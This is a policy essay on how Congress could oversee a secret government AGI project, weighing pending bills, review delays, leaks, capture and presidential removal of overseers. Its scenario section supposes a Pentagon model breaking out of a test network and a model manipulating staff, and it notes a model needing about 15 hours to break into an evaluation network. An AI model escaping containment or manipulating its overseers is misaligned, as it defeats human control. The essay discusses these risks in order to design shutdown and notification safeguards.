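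Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3 (Targeted News Service). It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Outsiders can't judge that comparison, because it was still unclear in October which models the administration's unpublished framework covers (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). The third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, relies on independent evaluators, as MONITOR does, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

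The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would begin almost at once, but most of the Act would take effect only after 18 months. By then, models would be 2.8 times as capable if capability doubled every year, or 64 times as capable if it doubled every three months.

All of these bills regulate companies and probably would not bind a government project. For example, the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor if they took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. A government laboratory would easily spend that much, but it would have no sales. The bill also excludes any "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Executive branch lawyers would normally be the first to judge what was lawful, as they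 were for the NSA's surveillance in 2001.

The companies working on a national project would meet those thresholds, so the bill might apply to the project through them. But the same definition would exclude much of their work done on government orders. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would probably never apply to a secret model, because nobody would be trying to release it. The SAFE AI Act could apply to one, since it covers internal use, but the evaluators would need permission to enter the program.

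Congress can bind federal facilities if it does so explicitly. In April 1992 the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past pollution at a uranium plant, because Congress had not clearly given up the government's immunity. That October Congress passed a law letting states fine federal facilities for breaking hazardous waste rules. A sentence in any of these bills applying it to federal agencies and their contractors, including classified work, would remove most of the doubt about whether it covers them. But the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire, would still enforce the law and would be unlikely to shut down a project that the president wanted.

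### What stronger oversight would cost

METR had ten business days to examine Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. If a board took that long at each of the three checkpoints between planning a model and using it internally, and all work stopped during the reviews, they would add six weeks per model. A project six months ahead of its rivals could absorb that delay.

An open-ended pause is a much greater drawback. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody yet knows how to write a full safety case for models far beyond today's, and that her rules would therefore delay AGI until researchers made scientific breakthroughs. She thinks the project should accept that delay. Forethought is more worried about falling behind and favors safeguards that do little to slow the government's use of AI, reasoning that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition.

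Who is right depends on how close the rivals are, and the people building AGI have a reason to exaggerate how close they are. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their haste on mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress. She would keep the analysts who track rivals strictly separate from the builders. Overseers should probably insist on this separation even if they reject the rest of her design, since every argument for skipping a review is likely to rest on those analysts' estimates.

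Overseers can also lose secrets. The joint committee's staff wrote a history of the hydrogen bomb program, and in January 1953 the physicist John Wheeler lost a secret paper from it on an overnight train to Washington. Nobody ever found the paper. Still, the spies who gave the Soviet Union the design of the atomic bomb worked inside the Manhattan Project. By Grimes's formula, adding 60 overseers to 600 insiders would raise the risk of exposure by about a tenth. Congress could reduce the damage from a leak by keeping the weights and training methods away from overseers who only need test results and logs.

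Capture is harder to prevent, because the project would employ many of the people qualified to judge it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting board members from independent groups such as METR. That pool is small, and a member who hoped to work for the project next would have a reason to avoid criticizing it. Banning members from joining the project for some years after they leave the board would help, but it would also make the board harder to staff.

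A president could also ignore the rules or dismiss the people who enforce them. In 2025 Trump removed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest model for a binding AGI board, and three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had found the NSA's phone records program unlawful. No statute can fully prevent this. The safeguards most likely to survive it don't depend on anyone the president can fire, such as an expiry date, an auditor who works for Congress, or a second copy of the logs. Congress could also require a technical lock on the model that opens only with keys from two separate offices. A president could order engineers to remove the lock, but that would take time and create witnesses.

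### A dangerous ability on a Friday night

Suppose a company is training a model for the Pentagon in a special access program, and the secretary of defense has waived normal reporting to Congress. One Friday night, an engineer sees that an early version has broken into a test network that everyone expected to keep it out.

Under current law, an employee who discovered that a model had an unexpected ability would report it to her manager and the program's security officer, and the news might reach the secretary of defense by the next morning. No statute requires anyone to tell Congress promptly. If the program counted as intelligence work, officials would have to keep the intelligence committees informed, but they could argue about whether a test result was significant enough to report. If it didn't, the chairs and senior minority members of the defense committees might read about the discovery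 in the annual report the following March.

The program manager, the secretary or the president could stop the work that night. The company's executives could try, but switching the model off without approval would violate Trump's June memorandum if officials considered the model a system the military depended on. An inspector general could open an inquiry on Monday, but no court would have a case before it.

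The bills would add little oversight. The MONITOR Act's approval rule would not apply, because nobody would be releasing the model. If the SAFE AI Act covered the program, a cleared evaluator might be on site, and the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order to the company.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed another bill in July, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. But Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model, so it might not cover a secret model, which might earn nothing. Even a covered company would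 have 15 days to report an incident to the Department of Homeland Security, far longer than the 15 hours or so that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed to break into the British institute's hardest network.

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules allow a much faster response. The engineer calls the designated duty officer that night, a colleague who can halt the training run. The duty officer has had no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. By ten o'clock the engineer has sent her reasons to the audit and risk teams. If they find the threat credible, the board and a senior official in the executive branch learn of it within several more hours. The president can also order a halt, but only through the duty officer, because the data center has no outside connection for a remote shutdown.

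Training then stays off until the board votes by a supermajority to resume, so the pause holds even if a member can't be reached. The rules would also need to cover copies of the model that staff were already using, since halting a training run doesn't stop those copies.

Congress is missing from this chain. Forethought's automatic alerts could include it by sending the log to a committee within minutes, if the committee had someone on duty with the right clearance. Congress could also require the project to notify the leaders of both parties on the defense committees within 48 hours of any emergency halt, which in this case would mean by nine on Sunday evening. The same deadline already applies to sensitive military cyber operations.

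That notice would matter most if the president ordered the project to carry on. On Saturday morning the duty officer would have a legally binding instruction from the board to keep the run off and an order from the president to restart it. The guards at the data center work for the president. If the officer obeyed the president, the committee leaders would learn of the halt a day after training had resumed, and that night they could only demand an explanation and threaten the project's next appropriation.
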